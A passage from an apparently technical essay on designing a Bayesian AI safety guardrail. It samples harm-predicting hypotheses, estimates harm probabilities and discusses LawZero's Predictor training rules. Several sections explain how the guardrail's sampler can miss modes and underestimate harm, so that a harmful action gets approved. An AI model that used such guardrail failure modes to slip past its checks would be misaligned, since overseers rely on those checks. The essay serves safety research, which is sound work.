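| 0.5 | 53% | 14% | 29% | 4% | 0.2% |
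| 1 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 76.5% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 79% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 84% | 7% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 89% |

In the target, the odds between two hypotheses are their posterior odds multiplied by the ratio of their harm probabilities raised to the power β. Harm is 600 times as probable under h3 as under h1, so the odds of h3 to h1 rise from 1:45 at β = 0 to about 13:1 at β = 1 and 8,000:1 at β = 2. At β = 2, h1 and h2 have almost no weight left, and raising β further only shifts weight among the alarming hypotheses. h4 overtakes h3 when β is about 5, and h5 overtakes h4 at about 58. As β goes to infinity, the target keeps only the hypotheses under which harm is most probable, however improbable those hypotheses are.

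When the action is safe, the search goes wrong at a much smaller β. If a summer trial on old pipes rules out h3 and h4, for example, the share of h5 is 6% at β = 1 but 92% at β = 2. Because the shares add up to one, a search with a large β returns something alarming about almost any action, so the city has to check the posterior of whatever it returns. At β = 1, by contrast, no hypothesis's share can exceed its posterior divided by the average harm probability.

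Values of β between 0 and 1 are a compromise. At β = 0.5, ten exact draws miss both h3 and h4 only 2% of the time, while h1 and h2 still appear often. A smaller β also reduces the effect of the harm scorer's errors. If the scorer overrates a hypothesis's harm tenfold, the hypothesis's weight grows about threefold at β = 0.5, compared with tenfold at β = 1.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which describes uncertainty about the world, from a decision posterior, which is a randomised rule for choosing something after seeing data. The target is a belief at β = 0 and a belief conditional on harm at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the 29% share that h3 receives only sets how often to look at it, though it is easy to misread as a belief.

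### What the normalising constant measures

The same identity holds without the exact posterior. Let c₀ be the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, and let c₁ be the same sum with each term multiplied by the harm probability. Then c₁ / c₀ is the average harm probability. The city can therefore estimate its risk by comparing the total weights of two unnormalized distributions, the second of which consists mostly of harmful hypotheses.

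According to *Expectation Programming* (2021), splitting the problem this way can make the error as small as one likes with only a handful of draws, given an ideal sampler for each part. Standard estimators have an error floor even with the best possible sampler. However, the city doesn't have ideal samplers.

Intermediate values of β help when the two distributions have little in common. Llorente, Martino and Delgado (2025), in *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration*, use the same family with any positive function in place of harm. The rate at which log Z(β) changes with β equals the mean of log harm(h) under the target at that β. Adding up these changes from β = 0 to β = 1 gives

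log (average harm probability) = ∫₀¹ E_β[log harm(h)] dβ

For the city, the mean of the natural logarithm is −6.59 at β = 0, −4.47 at β = 0.5 and −1.02 at β = 1. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of −4.14, which corresponds to an average harm probability of 1.60%, compared with the exact value of 1.57%. Using only the two endpoints would give 2.2%.

The formula needs a correction if some hypotheses predict exactly zero harm, because any β above 0 removes them. If h1 predicted no harm, the family would jump from the full posterior to the 10% of it that remains. The average within that 10% is 14.8%, which must be multiplied by 10% to give the correct overall average of 1.48%. A harm scorer that rounds small risks down to zero would create the same jump.

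Llorente and colleagues tested the method on bell-shaped distributions in 10, 25 and 50 dimensions, where they could calculate the right answer. When the posterior and the function-weighted distribution were close together in 10 dimensions, ordinary posterior sampling did about as well as methods that used the function. When the two were far apart, a path through 200 values of β, about half of them below 0.03, was much more accurate than posterior sampling. The path also beat a simpler method that used only the two endpoints, especially in high dimensions, but the simpler method was as good or better when the endpoints were close. For a guardrail, this suggests adding intermediate values of β only when harmful hypotheses look very different from ordinary ones. However, each test distribution had a single peak, so the results provide little evidence about missed modes.

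### Cut-offs, severities and temperatures

Raising harm to a power is one way to favour harmful hypotheses. The table compares three others, using settings that the next paragraphs explain.

| Target | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, only where harm is at least 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Posterior × exponential of severity | 28% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 69% |
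| (Posterior × harm) squared | 0.5% | 0.4% | 97% | 2.4% | 0.007% |

A hard cut-off keeps every hypothesis that predicts at least a chosen harm probability and discards the rest. Its normalising constant is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses it keeps, which is 2.21% here with a cut-off of 0.5. Since each of those hypotheses predicts a harm probability of at least 0.5, the average harm probability must be at least 1.1%, which is enough for the city to refuse. A cut-off therefore works well for deciding whether to veto an action, but less well for estimating the harm probability, because it ignores hypotheses that predict 0.49, however many there are. It gives an implausible, extreme hypothesis such as h5 no advantage over h3, because it leaves their posterior odds unchanged.

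Exponential weighting suits harms that vary in severity. It multiplies the posterior by exp(λ × severity), where severity might be the number of people poisoned and λ sets the strength of the weighting. Engineers use similar weightings to simulate rare failures. According to *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025), sampling distributions based on large deviations theory, the study of how unlikely events come about, are often close to optimal for estimating rare-event probabilities in queues, insurance and reliability. The paper also describes a circular problem in choosing an action: a good sampling distribution depends on the action, and finding a good action depends on the samples. A guardrail mostly avoids this problem because it checks an action that has already been proposed.

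In those applications, the model of the world is fixed and the rare event is an outcome within it. When the samples are hypotheses, exponential weighting can favor those that exaggerate the harm. Suppose the action would poison 2,000 people under h3, 5,000 under h4, 100,000 under h5, and nobody under h1 or h2. If the weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 10,000 victims, h5 gets 69% of the target distribution despite its posterior probability of one in ten thousand. Under a prior that shrinks with length, adding a zero to the number of victims divides a hypothesis's prior probability by about ten but multiplies the exponent by ten. If hypotheses can include any number of victims, the weights have an infinite total, and the target distribution does not exist without a cap on severity. Weighting by a power of the harm probability avoids this problem because a probability can't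 exceed 1, so Z(β) can't either.

Lowering the temperature means raising the whole product, posterior times harm, to a power above 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature to find a cautious theory, a technique long used in optimisation. At low enough temperatures, only the hypothesis with the largest product remains. For the city, this is h3, the hypothesis that the bound for independent data requires. The far-fetched h5 gets almost no weight, because its tiny posterior is also raised to the power.

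That makes the method vulnerable to splitting h3 into twenty variants, because raising the products to a power shrinks small ones disproportionately. At the fourth power, the twenty variants together have a 16% share and h4 has 78%. Under T_β, the variants together keep h3's original share for any β, because the target is proportional to the posterior and the twenty posteriors add up to h3's.

For Bengio's veto, β = 1 is suitable because it samples hypotheses in proportion to the quantity his test compares with the threshold. Estimating the average also requires samples at β = 1, plus samples from the posterior or at values of β between 0 and 1. To retrain a sampler, the city should probably use a spread of values from 0 to 1, since a missed hypothesis may be harmless. The plausible-set bound requires finding the highest harm within the set, so a large β is appropriate if the search rejects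 anything outside the set. Otherwise, the search will end up at h5.

### Approximating the posterior with the decision in mind

The same question arises whenever a model is too simple to represent the whole posterior and someone must choose which parts to get right. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argued that the approximation should depend on the decision. They judge an approximation by the extra expected loss, under the exact posterior, from taking the action that is best under the approximation. If the approximation and the exact posterior lead to the same action, the extra loss is zero, however badly the approximation fits otherwise.

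Their example is a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the meltdown temperature. A single bell curve can't match both peaks. One standard method puts the curve on the large peak and ignores the small one. Another matches the overall mean and spread but underestimates the chance of a meltdown, so the operator leaves the plant running when the exact posterior would favour shutting it down. A curve chosen with the decision in mind can lead to a shutdown even if it fits the posterior poorly.

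Finding such a curve directly would require the exact expected losses, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed an algorithm that alternates between fitting the approximation to a posterior weighted by the utility of the current decision and picking the best decision under the new approximation. Utility here means a constant M minus the loss.

They tested the new algorithm on 100 synthetic classification problems with 15 training points each. Missing a positive case carried a loss of 1, and a false alarm carried a loss between 0.05 and 1. A score of 0 meant decisions as good as those from the exact posterior, and 1 meant the opposite decision every time. With a false-alarm loss of 0.19 and test points like the training points, the new algorithm scored 0.0084, against 0.0099 for the same kind of approximation without calibration. With the most lopsided losses, the scores were 0.1890 and 0.1891,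 so calibration made almost no difference where it should have mattered most. Expectation propagation, a better general-purpose approximation that ignores the losses, scored 0.0011 and 0.0033 on the same two tests.

*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) combined the two ideas. On a version of the reactor problem, its method shifted the fitted bell curve towards the meltdown peak and led to a shutdown, while three alternatives, including an earlier loss-calibrated method, left the reactor running. But in the paper's classification benchmark, none of the differences between calibrated and uncalibrated versions was statistically significant. Both experiments concern fitting a simple curve to a known model, so they are only indirect evidence about searching for hypotheses. They suggest that improving the sampler in general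 may help more than tuning it to the harm.

A guardrail that borrowed the utility weighting unchanged would also give too little weight to the harmful hypotheses. For the decision to approve the inhibitor, with a loss of 1 if it poisons people and M equal to 1, utility is one minus harm. The weighted posterior of h3 then falls from 2% to 0.8%, h4 from 0.2% to 0.01%, and h5 to zero. Morais and Pillow's method gave more weight to the meltdown because, in their example, the utility of a shutdown is higher when the reactor is really overheating. A search for reasons to refuse an action has to weight hypotheses by the action's loss.

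Other methods keep the approximate posterior and correct the decisions or predictions made from it. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) trains a new decision rule to suit the approximate posterior and reports clearly better results than a loss-calibrated method in some cases. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the predictions, whichever algorithm produced them. Both methods avoid repeating the inference for every new loss, which would suit a guardrail that checks many actions, but neither can recover a mode that the approximate posterior missed.

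The most recent theory, Plummer's *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026), makes this limit precise. It measures the smallest change to an approximate posterior, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would make its decision acceptable. A finite change can only reweight hypotheses that already have some probability. If the city's sampler gives h3 and h4 no probability, the smallest change that lifts its average to 1% increases the weight of h5 about eightyfold. The city would then refuse the inhibitor because of a poisoning story, without its engineers having looked at the pipes. Plummer also shows that a restricted family of approximations may be unable to make the changes that matter to a decision, or may make them only through an unnecessarily large change.

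### Scoring partial hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues note that a hypothesis that fully explained all the data would usually be too large to search for or calculate with. A partial hypothesis briefly describes what could go wrong and leaves other details open. Bengio also suggests that a network could generate partial causal graphs, which specify some causes and effects and omit the rest. The hypotheses in the water example are partial. For example, "It releases lead from old pipes" does not specify how many homes have such pipes or how acidic the water is.

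To score a partial hypothesis s, treat it as the set of all complete hypotheses that agree with it. Its posterior is the sum of their posteriors, and its harm probability is their average harm, weighted by posterior:

P(s | D) × harm(s) = Σ P(h | D) × harm(h), over every h that agrees with s

For example, "the inhibitor reacts with something in the network" covers h2, h3 and h4. Its posterior is 9.99% and its harm probability is 14.7%. Their product is 1.47%, which equals the sum of the three separate products, so at β = 1 it makes no difference whether the city scores the broad hypothesis or its parts. At β = 2, the broad hypothesis scores less than a quarter of what its parts score together. Averaging the harm probabilities dilutes the lead hypothesis with the harmless one, and squaring the average magnifies the dilution. This is another reason to prefer β = 1 when hypotheses differ in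 how much detail they give.

Partial hypotheses also solve the problem of the twenty variants, because "it releases lead" covers them all, with a product of 1.2%. The broadest partial hypothesis, "something happens", covers every hypothesis, and its product is the average harm probability. So if Bengio's test allows arbitrarily broad partial hypotheses, it rejects exactly the actions that a test of the average would reject. The useful ones are narrow enough for someone to judge and broad enough to cover a substantial share of the posterior. Their products can't be added together, because "it releases lead" and "it corrodes metal" may both include h3, which would then be counted twice.

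Scoring a story is hard because it leaves details unspecified, and nobody can list every complete hypothesis that agrees with it. One approach is to sample the missing details from the prior many times, then average the resulting harm probabilities, giving more weight to versions that predicted the data well. A sampler that fills in the details badly will score the story inaccurately, so the problem of missed modes recurs on a smaller scale. For example, if the sampler always chooses a city with modern plumbing, the story "it releases lead" will look harmless.

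Assuming the worst about every unspecified detail avoids that mistake but gives vague hypotheses too much weight. "The inhibitor reacts with something" would get h4's harm probability of 0.95, making its product 9.5%, more than six times the correct figure. A sufficiently vague story would then block any action. Scoring only the text has a similar fault, because a prior based on length makes a short, vague story look probable before anyone has checked which complete hypotheses it covers.

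People can often make the judgements for a single story directly. The chemists need to judge how probable it was before the trial that the inhibitor releases lead, how likely the trial's results were if it does compared with if it doesn't, and how likely mass poisoning is if it does. The first two judgements give the posterior, and multiplying that by the third gives the score. The chemists don't need a complete theory of the city's water for any of these, but for the third, somebody has to find out how many homes still have lead pipes.

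## Training a sampler to generate harm-predicting hypotheses

The city could work out how often to draw h3 and h4 because it had a complete list of five hypotheses. Without such a list, it has to train a sampler to draw hypotheses in roughly the right proportions. Generative flow networks are a natural candidate because training them requires only a score for each finished hypothesis. The city can calculate that score, prior times likelihood times harm, for any hypothesis.

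### Building a hypothesis one step at a time

A flow network starts with nothing and adds one piece at a time until it decides to stop. For the inhibitor, the pieces might be short clauses: it reacts with a metal, the metal is lead, the lead is in old pipes. At each step a neural network, the forward policy, assigns a probability to every piece it could add next. Multiplying the probabilities along a path τ gives the probability of the whole path, P_F(τ). Training should make the probability of finishing at a hypothesis h proportional to a reward. For the harm-weighted target with β = 1, the reward is

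R(h) = P(h) × P(D | h) × harm(h)

The same clauses can come in different orders, so many paths may lead to one hypothesis. Its probability is the sum over all those paths, which may be far too many to add up. A training method called trajectory balance avoids the sum with a backward policy, P_B(τ | h). This starts from the finished hypothesis and assigns a probability to each order in which the network could have built it. For any one hypothesis, these probabilities add up to 1. Trajectory balance then requires every path to satisfy

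Z × P_F(τ) = R(h) × P_B(τ | h)

where Z is a single number that the network learns along with everything else. Adding up both sides over all the paths that end at h removes P_B and leaves Z × P_F(h) = R(h), so the network samples each hypothesis in proportion to its reward. Adding up over all hypotheses as well shows that Z is the total reward. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

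L(τ) = [log Z + log P_F(τ) − log P(h) − log P(D | h) − log harm(h) − log P_B(τ | h)]²

The backward policy can simply give every order the same probability. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), with any fixed backward policy the loss has a single global minimum, at which the network samples the target correctly. The harm scorer's output needs a small floor, such as one in a billion, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

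To work through one training step, we first divide all the rewards by the sum of prior times likelihood, so that they match the products in the city's table. The reward of h3 is then 0.012 and the correct Z is 0.0157. Suppose the network can write h3 in two orders, and an early version follows each with probability 0.0001. The left side of the balance condition is 0.0157 × 0.0001, and the right side is 0.012 × 1/2, about 3,800 times larger. The logarithm of 3,800 is about 8.24, and the loss is its square, about 68. A training step on this path raises the probability of each choice along it. But this network writes h3 only once in 5,000 attempts, so training may take a long time to reach this step.

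The trajectory balance loss makes good use of a reward when the sampler finds one. Earlier losses compared neighbouring states, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) acknowledges that they need many updates to carry an unexpected reward at the end of a path back to the first choices. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss that corrects the whole path at once, though its training signal can be noisier on long paths.

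### Reading a harm probability from two constants

The learned constants are useful in their own right. Suppose the city trains one network with prior times likelihood as its reward and a second with harm included. Their constants, Z₀ and Z₁, should approach the two totals whose ratio is the average harm probability, so

estimated harm = exp(log Z₁ − log Z₀)

The networks learn log Z₁ and log Z₀, so an error in either one multiplies the estimate by some factor. If log Z₁ is too low by 0.5, the city's estimate falls from 1.57% to 0.95%, and the guardrail approves the inhibitor. If log Z₀ is also too high by 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.58%. Errors of the same size in the same direction cancel, but two separately trained networks are not guaranteed to make matching errors.

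A network that misses a mode can still satisfy the balance condition on every hypothesis it visits, with Z equal to the combined reward of those hypotheses. Gaps in the harm-weighted network are the dangerous ones because they lower the estimate. If that network misses h3 and the ordinary network misses nothing, the estimate falls to 0.37%. If instead the ordinary network misses h3 and h4 and the harm-weighted network misses nothing, the estimate rises slightly, to 1.60%.

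### Adapting a sampler that already exists

A city that already has a posterior sampler might prefer to adapt it. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, introduced a method for this called relative trajectory balance. They developed it for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other object through a long series of small steps. It keeps the existing sampler fixed and trains a second one, often starting from a copy of the first, so that every path satisfies

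Z × P_new(τ) = harm(h) × P_old(τ)

Here harm serves as the paper's "constraint", which can be any positive function. Summing over all paths shows that Z equals the average harm under the old sampler. The city therefore needs only one learned constant, though an additive error in its logarithm becomes a multiplicative error in the estimate.

In an illustrative test, the original diffusion model produced points in 25 clusters, and the constraint allowed only nine of them. Relative trajectory balance came close to the correct distribution. Reinforcement learning collapsed onto some of the clusters. A tuned penalty for straying from the original model prevented the collapse but gave inaccurate proportions. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) argues that the method is equivalent to an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. If so, the poor results probably reflect the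 particular algorithms in the comparison, not reinforcement learning in general.

The test also favored the method, because the original model already covered all 25 clusters. The city's sampler doesn't cover h3. Suppose it gives h3 a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, and almost never produces h4. The adapted sampler should then produce h3 only about once in 3,000 draws, although the correct share is 76.5%. Including h3 in the training examples doesn't help, because relative trajectory balance treats the old sampler's probabilities as correct, so the loss would still push h3's share toward one in 3,000.

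Plain trajectory balance avoids this problem for hypotheses because the reward uses the actual prior and likelihood. Users of diffusion models often can't use the plain method. *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025) explains that it would need the probability of a finished object, which a diffusion model can't readily provide. The city can calculate its prior and likelihood, so it should probably start with a copy of the old network and train it on the full reward.

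The city will not want to train a new network for every chemical. Venkatraman and colleagues show how to condition a single network on other variables. For a guardrail, the network would take the proposed action a and its context c as inputs, the reward would use harm(h | a, c), and a learned function log Z(a, c) would replace the constant. Once trained, this function could quickly estimate the harm of a new action without drawing any hypotheses. But for an action unlike those in training, the estimate is only an extrapolation, so the city should still draw and score hypotheses.

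### Searching when the question arrives

The city could instead do more of the computation when an action comes up for review. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of unfinished hypotheses and extends them one step at a time. After each step it copies the promising ones and drops the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies this to text and learns "twist functions" that estimate how promising an unfinished text is. For a guardrail, the ideal twist would be the average harm predicted by all possible completions of a hypothesis.

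Suppose a correct posterior sampler starts 1,000 hypotheses, and about 900 begin with "the inhibitor is stable" and 100 with "the inhibitor reacts with something in the network". The average harm is 0.1% for the first group and 14.7% for the second. After one round of copying and dropping, about 94% of the population is in the second group, and the search can concentrate on what the inhibitor reacts with. But copying can't introduce a hypothesis whose opening isn't already in the population. The twist can also discard a dangerous hypothesis too early if the hypothesis looks harmless until its last clause.

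The method also estimates the normalising constant. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, so it serves as a lower bound on the logarithm of the constant. The paper adds an upper bound, which requires an exact sample from the target. Researchers can use the two bounds to measure how far a sampler is from its target. The city doesn't have an exact sample from its harm-weighted target, so it could use the upper bound only on test problems where it already knew the answer.

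Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a finished hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a change. In the simplest version, where a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the chain always accepts a hypothesis with a higher reward. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the new reward divided by the old one. From h3, it would accept a proposed move to h4 about 16% of the time. The chain uses only ratios of rewards, so it doesn't need the normalising constant, but it also doesn't provide it. The method works well for refining a hypothesis, for example by trying other metals in place of copper, but badly when every route to a better hypothesis passes through implausible ones, because it rejects nearly all moves to them.

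Neither method needs a finished harm-weighted network, so they suit a city that reviews one chemical a year. A guardrail that checks thousands of actions an hour would use much less compute with a trained sampler.

### Why the harm-weighted sampler has missed modes of its own

Harm raises the reward of h3, but this affects training only after the network has written h3, so the harm-weighted network can miss modes for the same reason as the posterior network. In one respect it may be worse off, because once it finds one harmful hypothesis, the large reward shifts probability towards that hypothesis and away from the varied drafts that might have led to another.

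Suppose the sampler finds h4 and misses h3. About half of its output is then h4, which is plausible and alarming, so the search seems to be working. But the harm estimate is 0.37%, and the city approves the inhibitor. A posterior sampler that produced no harm-predicting hypotheses might have made someone suspicious.

Training the two networks separately offers some protection, because they may miss different hypotheses, and each can learn from what the other finds.

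### Training on hypotheses the network would not write

The usual remedy is off-policy training, which uses paths from sources other than the network itself. Trajectory balance allows this because its condition should hold on every path, regardless of source. If a chemist writes down h3, the backward policy can generate orders in which the network might have built it, and each order gives a training step. Training more on h3 doesn't change the target, although a small network may become less accurate on other hypotheses.

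A simple way to find new paths is to let the network occasionally take a random step. The network can also revisit hypotheses from earlier in training, stored in a replay buffer, with priority for those that had a high reward or a high loss. Local search takes a finished hypothesis, removes its last few pieces and rebuilds it differently. All three methods start close to what the network already produces, so they tend to miss modes far from any it has found.

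*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi et al., 2024) trains a second flow network, the Teacher, to propose objects on which the first, the Student, has a high loss. The Student trains on these objects, but its target stays the same. As the Student's loss falls in one region, so does the Teacher's reward there, and the Teacher shifts its proposals to other regions. Unlike a replay buffer, which can only return to places that training has already visited, the Teacher can generalise to new ones. For example, if the Student has a high loss on hypotheses about copper, the Teacher may also propose hypotheses about lead.

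The Teacher's reward for an object x is approximately

R_T(x) = [ε + w × δ(x)²] × R(x)^α

where δ is the Student's balance error before squaring and ε is a small constant. The weight w is 20 when the Student samples the object too rarely and 1 when it samples it too often. In the earlier example δ was 8.2 for h3, so the bracket is about 1,360. For a hypothesis that the Student oversamples by a factor of e, it is about 1. The exponent α makes the Teacher favour objects that also have a high reward. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.5 in most tasks and to 0 in the grids described next. If the Student's reward includes harm, a positive α also draws the Teacher towards harmful hypotheses.

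The paper's hardest test of exploration used a set of artificial grids. The network starts in one corner, can only move away from it, and receives a reward that depends on where it stops. To reach the highest rewards, it must cross cells with almost no reward, and it can settle instead in a region with a moderate reward. The table shows the average number of high-reward cells found over five runs.

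| Training method | Two dimensions (2,601 cells to find) | Four dimensions, small (81) | Four dimensions, large (1,296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own paths | 734 (28%) | 6.6 (8%) | 16.6 (1.3%) |
| With occasional random steps | 673 (26%) | 6.6 (8%) | 24.2 (1.9%) |
| With replay of high-loss cells | 2,055 (79%) | 16.0 (20%) | 46.6 (3.6%) |
| With replay of high-reward cells | 2,165 (83%) | 38.8 (48%) | 120.4 (9.3%) |
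| With a Teacher | 2,453 (94%) | 51.4 (63%) | 246.6 (19%) |

The Teacher found the most high-reward cells in every grid, but on the largest it missed four-fifths of them. That grid has about a million possible stopping points, and each method could evaluate 384,000 rewards. Picking that many stopping points uniformly at random would find about 31% of the high-reward cells on average. So the experiment is good evidence about which training method explores best, but all of them did poorly for the amount of computation. Random picking isn't an alternative for hypotheses, because there are far too many.

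Finding a mode is also easier than sampling it in the right proportion. On the largest grid, the Student with a Teacher found fifteen times as many high-reward cells as the network that used only its own paths, but the two were essentially the same distance from the target distribution (1.634 and 1.635 on the paper's scale). Wrong proportions hardly matter for a veto, but they matter a great deal for estimating the probability of harm.

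Kim and colleagues also tested how well each method estimates a normalising constant. One task was a 32-dimensional distribution with many separate peaks, where the constant's true logarithm is 164.70. The network's estimate was 162.02 after training on its own paths, 162.58 with high-loss replay, and 164.68 with the Teacher. Because these are logarithms, the first estimate's error of 2.7 makes the constant about 15 times too small. The same error in log Z₁ would lower the city's harm estimate from 1.57% to 0.11%, while the Teacher's error would change it by about 2% of its value.

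The Teacher's advantage was less uniform across four tasks of designing molecules and genetic sequences. Training with the Teacher found more modes than training on the network's own paths in all four, most clearly in the largest. High-loss replay also clearly beat high-reward replay there, the reverse of the grid results, so neither kind of replay is reliably better.

Using a Teacher requires training a second network, which can also miss modes. Kim and colleagues warn that in a much larger space the Teacher may focus on only a few of the regions the Student misses, and they suggest using several Teachers. Younis and colleagues tried a similar idea by dividing a search among many learners, without Teachers. Other recent work combines these techniques. For example, *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) adds local search and filtering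 to relative trajectory balance.

None of these experiments involved hypotheses about harm. Kim and colleagues name Bayesian causal discovery, which infers what causes what from data, as a future application for the Teacher. Causal discovery would be much closer to the city's problem than a grid is.

### LawZero's Explainer

The safety case LawZero published in July 2026 has a component with a similar job, the Explainer, which proposes statements for the Predictor to assess. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Explainer can also propose a structure showing which statements depend on which, and the Predictor can average its answers over several sets of statements. During training, the statements let the Predictor learn about facts that no one has observed directly.

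When a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer's proposals must include the statement that the claim is true. For example, if the manufacturer's brochure describes the inhibitor as inert, the Explainer must propose "the inhibitor is inert" for the Predictor to assess. If the query involves a chemist's published warning about lead, the Explainer must also propose that the warning is true. But nothing requires the Explainer to propose a danger that nobody has written about, such as h4.

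The paper also has no mechanism for favouring statements that predict harm. The adversarial search it suggests is for dangerous Predictors, as a way to test the safety argument. For a guardrail query about harm, the Explainer should look for statements relevant to harm. Both "the inhibitor releases lead" and "the inhibitor is stable" are relevant, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the first.

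Adding such a preference should be less risky here than in an ordinary sampler, because the Explainer only selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. Suppose the Explainer always proposes the lead hypothesis. A correct Predictor gives that statement a probability of 2%, with harm at 60% if it is true and 0.375% if it is false. The average is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.00375, or 1.57%, the same as before. The choice of statements would never change a perfect Predictor's answer. If the Predictor is imperfect, the preference helps by making it assess the lead hypothesis directly, which it might not otherwise do. But if the Predictor tends to overrate whatever it assesses in detail, proposing only dangers will push its estimates up.

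### Does harm-weighted training break LawZero's rules?

Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor whose answers aren't influenced by the effects they would have. Requirement 3.36 therefore forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. It still allows training the Predictor to predict consequences, including harmful ones.

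Requirement 5.4 is a similar idea, stated as a symmetry. Suppose a fair draw next year will decide whether the inhibitor goes first to homes or to a factory's cooling system. Swapping those two futures, with everything that follows from them, changes neither the past nor any prior probability. Training must then treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike. A training process that favoured Predictors whose answers steered the inhibitor towards the factory would violate the requirement.

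Under Requirement 5.17, a minimum share of the training questions must be about harm, but the mix must also respect the symmetry. If many questions are about whether residents will be poisoned after the draw, equally many must be about the mirror-image event at the factory.

The paper does not discuss harm-weighted hypotheses, so the rest of this argument is an inference from its requirements. The basic idea of harm-weighting seems compatible with Requirement 3.36 because it ranks hypotheses, not Predictors. If it only determines which hypotheses the Predictor trains on, the Predictor can still improve its score only by moving closer to the posterior. Rewarding the system whenever the city refused an action, or whenever residents stayed healthy afterwards, would clearly violate the requirement.

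The symmetry is harder to satisfy. A sampler that favors harmful futures will generate more questions about homes than about the factory, which violates Requirement 5.17 unless someone adds the mirror-image questions. But the requirement swaps only futures and keeps the past and the causal laws behind it fixed. Whether the inhibitor dissolves lead should count as such a law, so swapping futures doesn't affect that question, and the designers can include it in training as often as they like. The city could therefore get most of what it needs by using harm to decide which chemical mechanisms to study.

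If the Predictor's own harm estimates set the weights, a Predictor that underrates the danger of lead will get fewer training questions about lead, and its mistake will last longer. Using these estimates also breaks Requirement 5.4, because the swapped Predictor would give different estimates and so receive different questions. A harm scorer fixed before training avoids both problems, at least for questions about mechanisms.

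Harm-weighted training is also in tension with the paper's statement that the choice of harm event affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, because it would let that choice shape what the Predictor learns. The statement is probably too strong even for LawZero's own design, since Requirement 5.17 already lets the choice shape learning to some extent by using the harm event to define which questions need a minimum share.

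A Teacher might fit the rules better than a sampler that prefers harm. The paper says that a learned component that chooses which tools to call should be judged by whether it lowers the training loss, not by its effect on the world. By analogy, a Teacher for the Explainer could look for the statements about physical mechanisms that the Predictor gets most wrong, within a list of topics that people had marked in advance as relevant to safety. It would focus on lead if the Predictor misjudged lead, and move to other topics once the Predictor had learned.

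The most cautious option is to keep the harm-weighted sampler out of the Predictor's training. LawZero's design allows the code around the Predictor to use predicted consequences if the criteria are explicit and audited. A separate sampler could therefore suggest harm-predicting hypotheses when a query arrives, without changing the Predictor. The city would then get an assessment of h3 each time it asked about the inhibitor, but a Predictor that rated h3 at one in a million would still give it that rating.

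## Turning harm-weighted samples into a harm probability

Suppose the city has a sampler that reproduces the harm-weighted target at β = 1 perfectly. It draws a hundred hypotheses, scores the harm each one predicts and takes the mean. The result is about 58%, although the average harm probability is 1.57%. The expected value of that mean is

Σ P(h | D) × harm(h)² / Σ P(h | D) × harm(h) = 0.00911 / 0.01568 = 58%

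The 58% counts harm twice, once when the sampler picks the hypotheses and again when the harm scorer rates them. It is the probability that the inhibitor would poison a second city just like the first, given that it had already poisoned one. A guardrail that used this number would refuse nearly everything. For example, if a summer trial ruled out h3 and h4, the average harm probability would be 0.18%, well under the threshold, but the mean over harm-weighted draws would be 6%, almost all of it from the far-fetched h5.

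### Importance weights

The correction is to weight each draw by how much the sampler overproduces or underproduces it. Let q(h) be the proposal distribution, the probability with which the sampler actually generates h. The importance weight is

w(h) = P(h | D) / q(h)

and the estimate from n draws is the mean of w(h) × harm(h). To check that this is right on average, take the expected value of one term:

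Σ q(h) × [P(h | D) / q(h)] × harm(h) = Σ P(h | D) × harm(h)

The proposal q cancels, which leaves the average harm probability. But the sums include only hypotheses that the sampler can generate, so the estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every hypothesis that has a positive posterior and predicts a positive chance of harm. Each such hypothesis that q leaves out lowers the expected estimate by its product in the city's table, which is 1.2 percentage points for h3. Leaving out a hypothesis that predicts no harm does not bias this estimate.

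An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot from sample to sample, and how much depends on q. Write μ for the average harm probability. If q is exactly the harm-weighted target, then q(h) = P(h | D) × harm(h) / μ, and

w(h) × harm(h) = μ

for every hypothesis. If the city draws h3, the weight is 0.026 and the harm probability is 0.6. If it draws h1, the weight is 15.7 and the harm probability is 0.001. Both products are 1.57%, so one draw is enough and the variance is zero.

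Calculating these weights requires the exact posterior and the exact probabilities of the target, whose normalising constant is μ, so anyone who could calculate them would already know μ. The result is still useful for deciding where to sample.

### When the posterior has an unknown constant

For any hypothesis, the city can calculate u(h), the prior times the likelihood. This equals the posterior multiplied by an unknown constant, c₀. Weights based on u are therefore all too large or too small by the same factor, which disappears if the city divides by their sum. The result is the self-normalised estimator:

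estimate = Σ v(h) × harm(h) / Σ v(h), where v(h) = u(h) / q(h)

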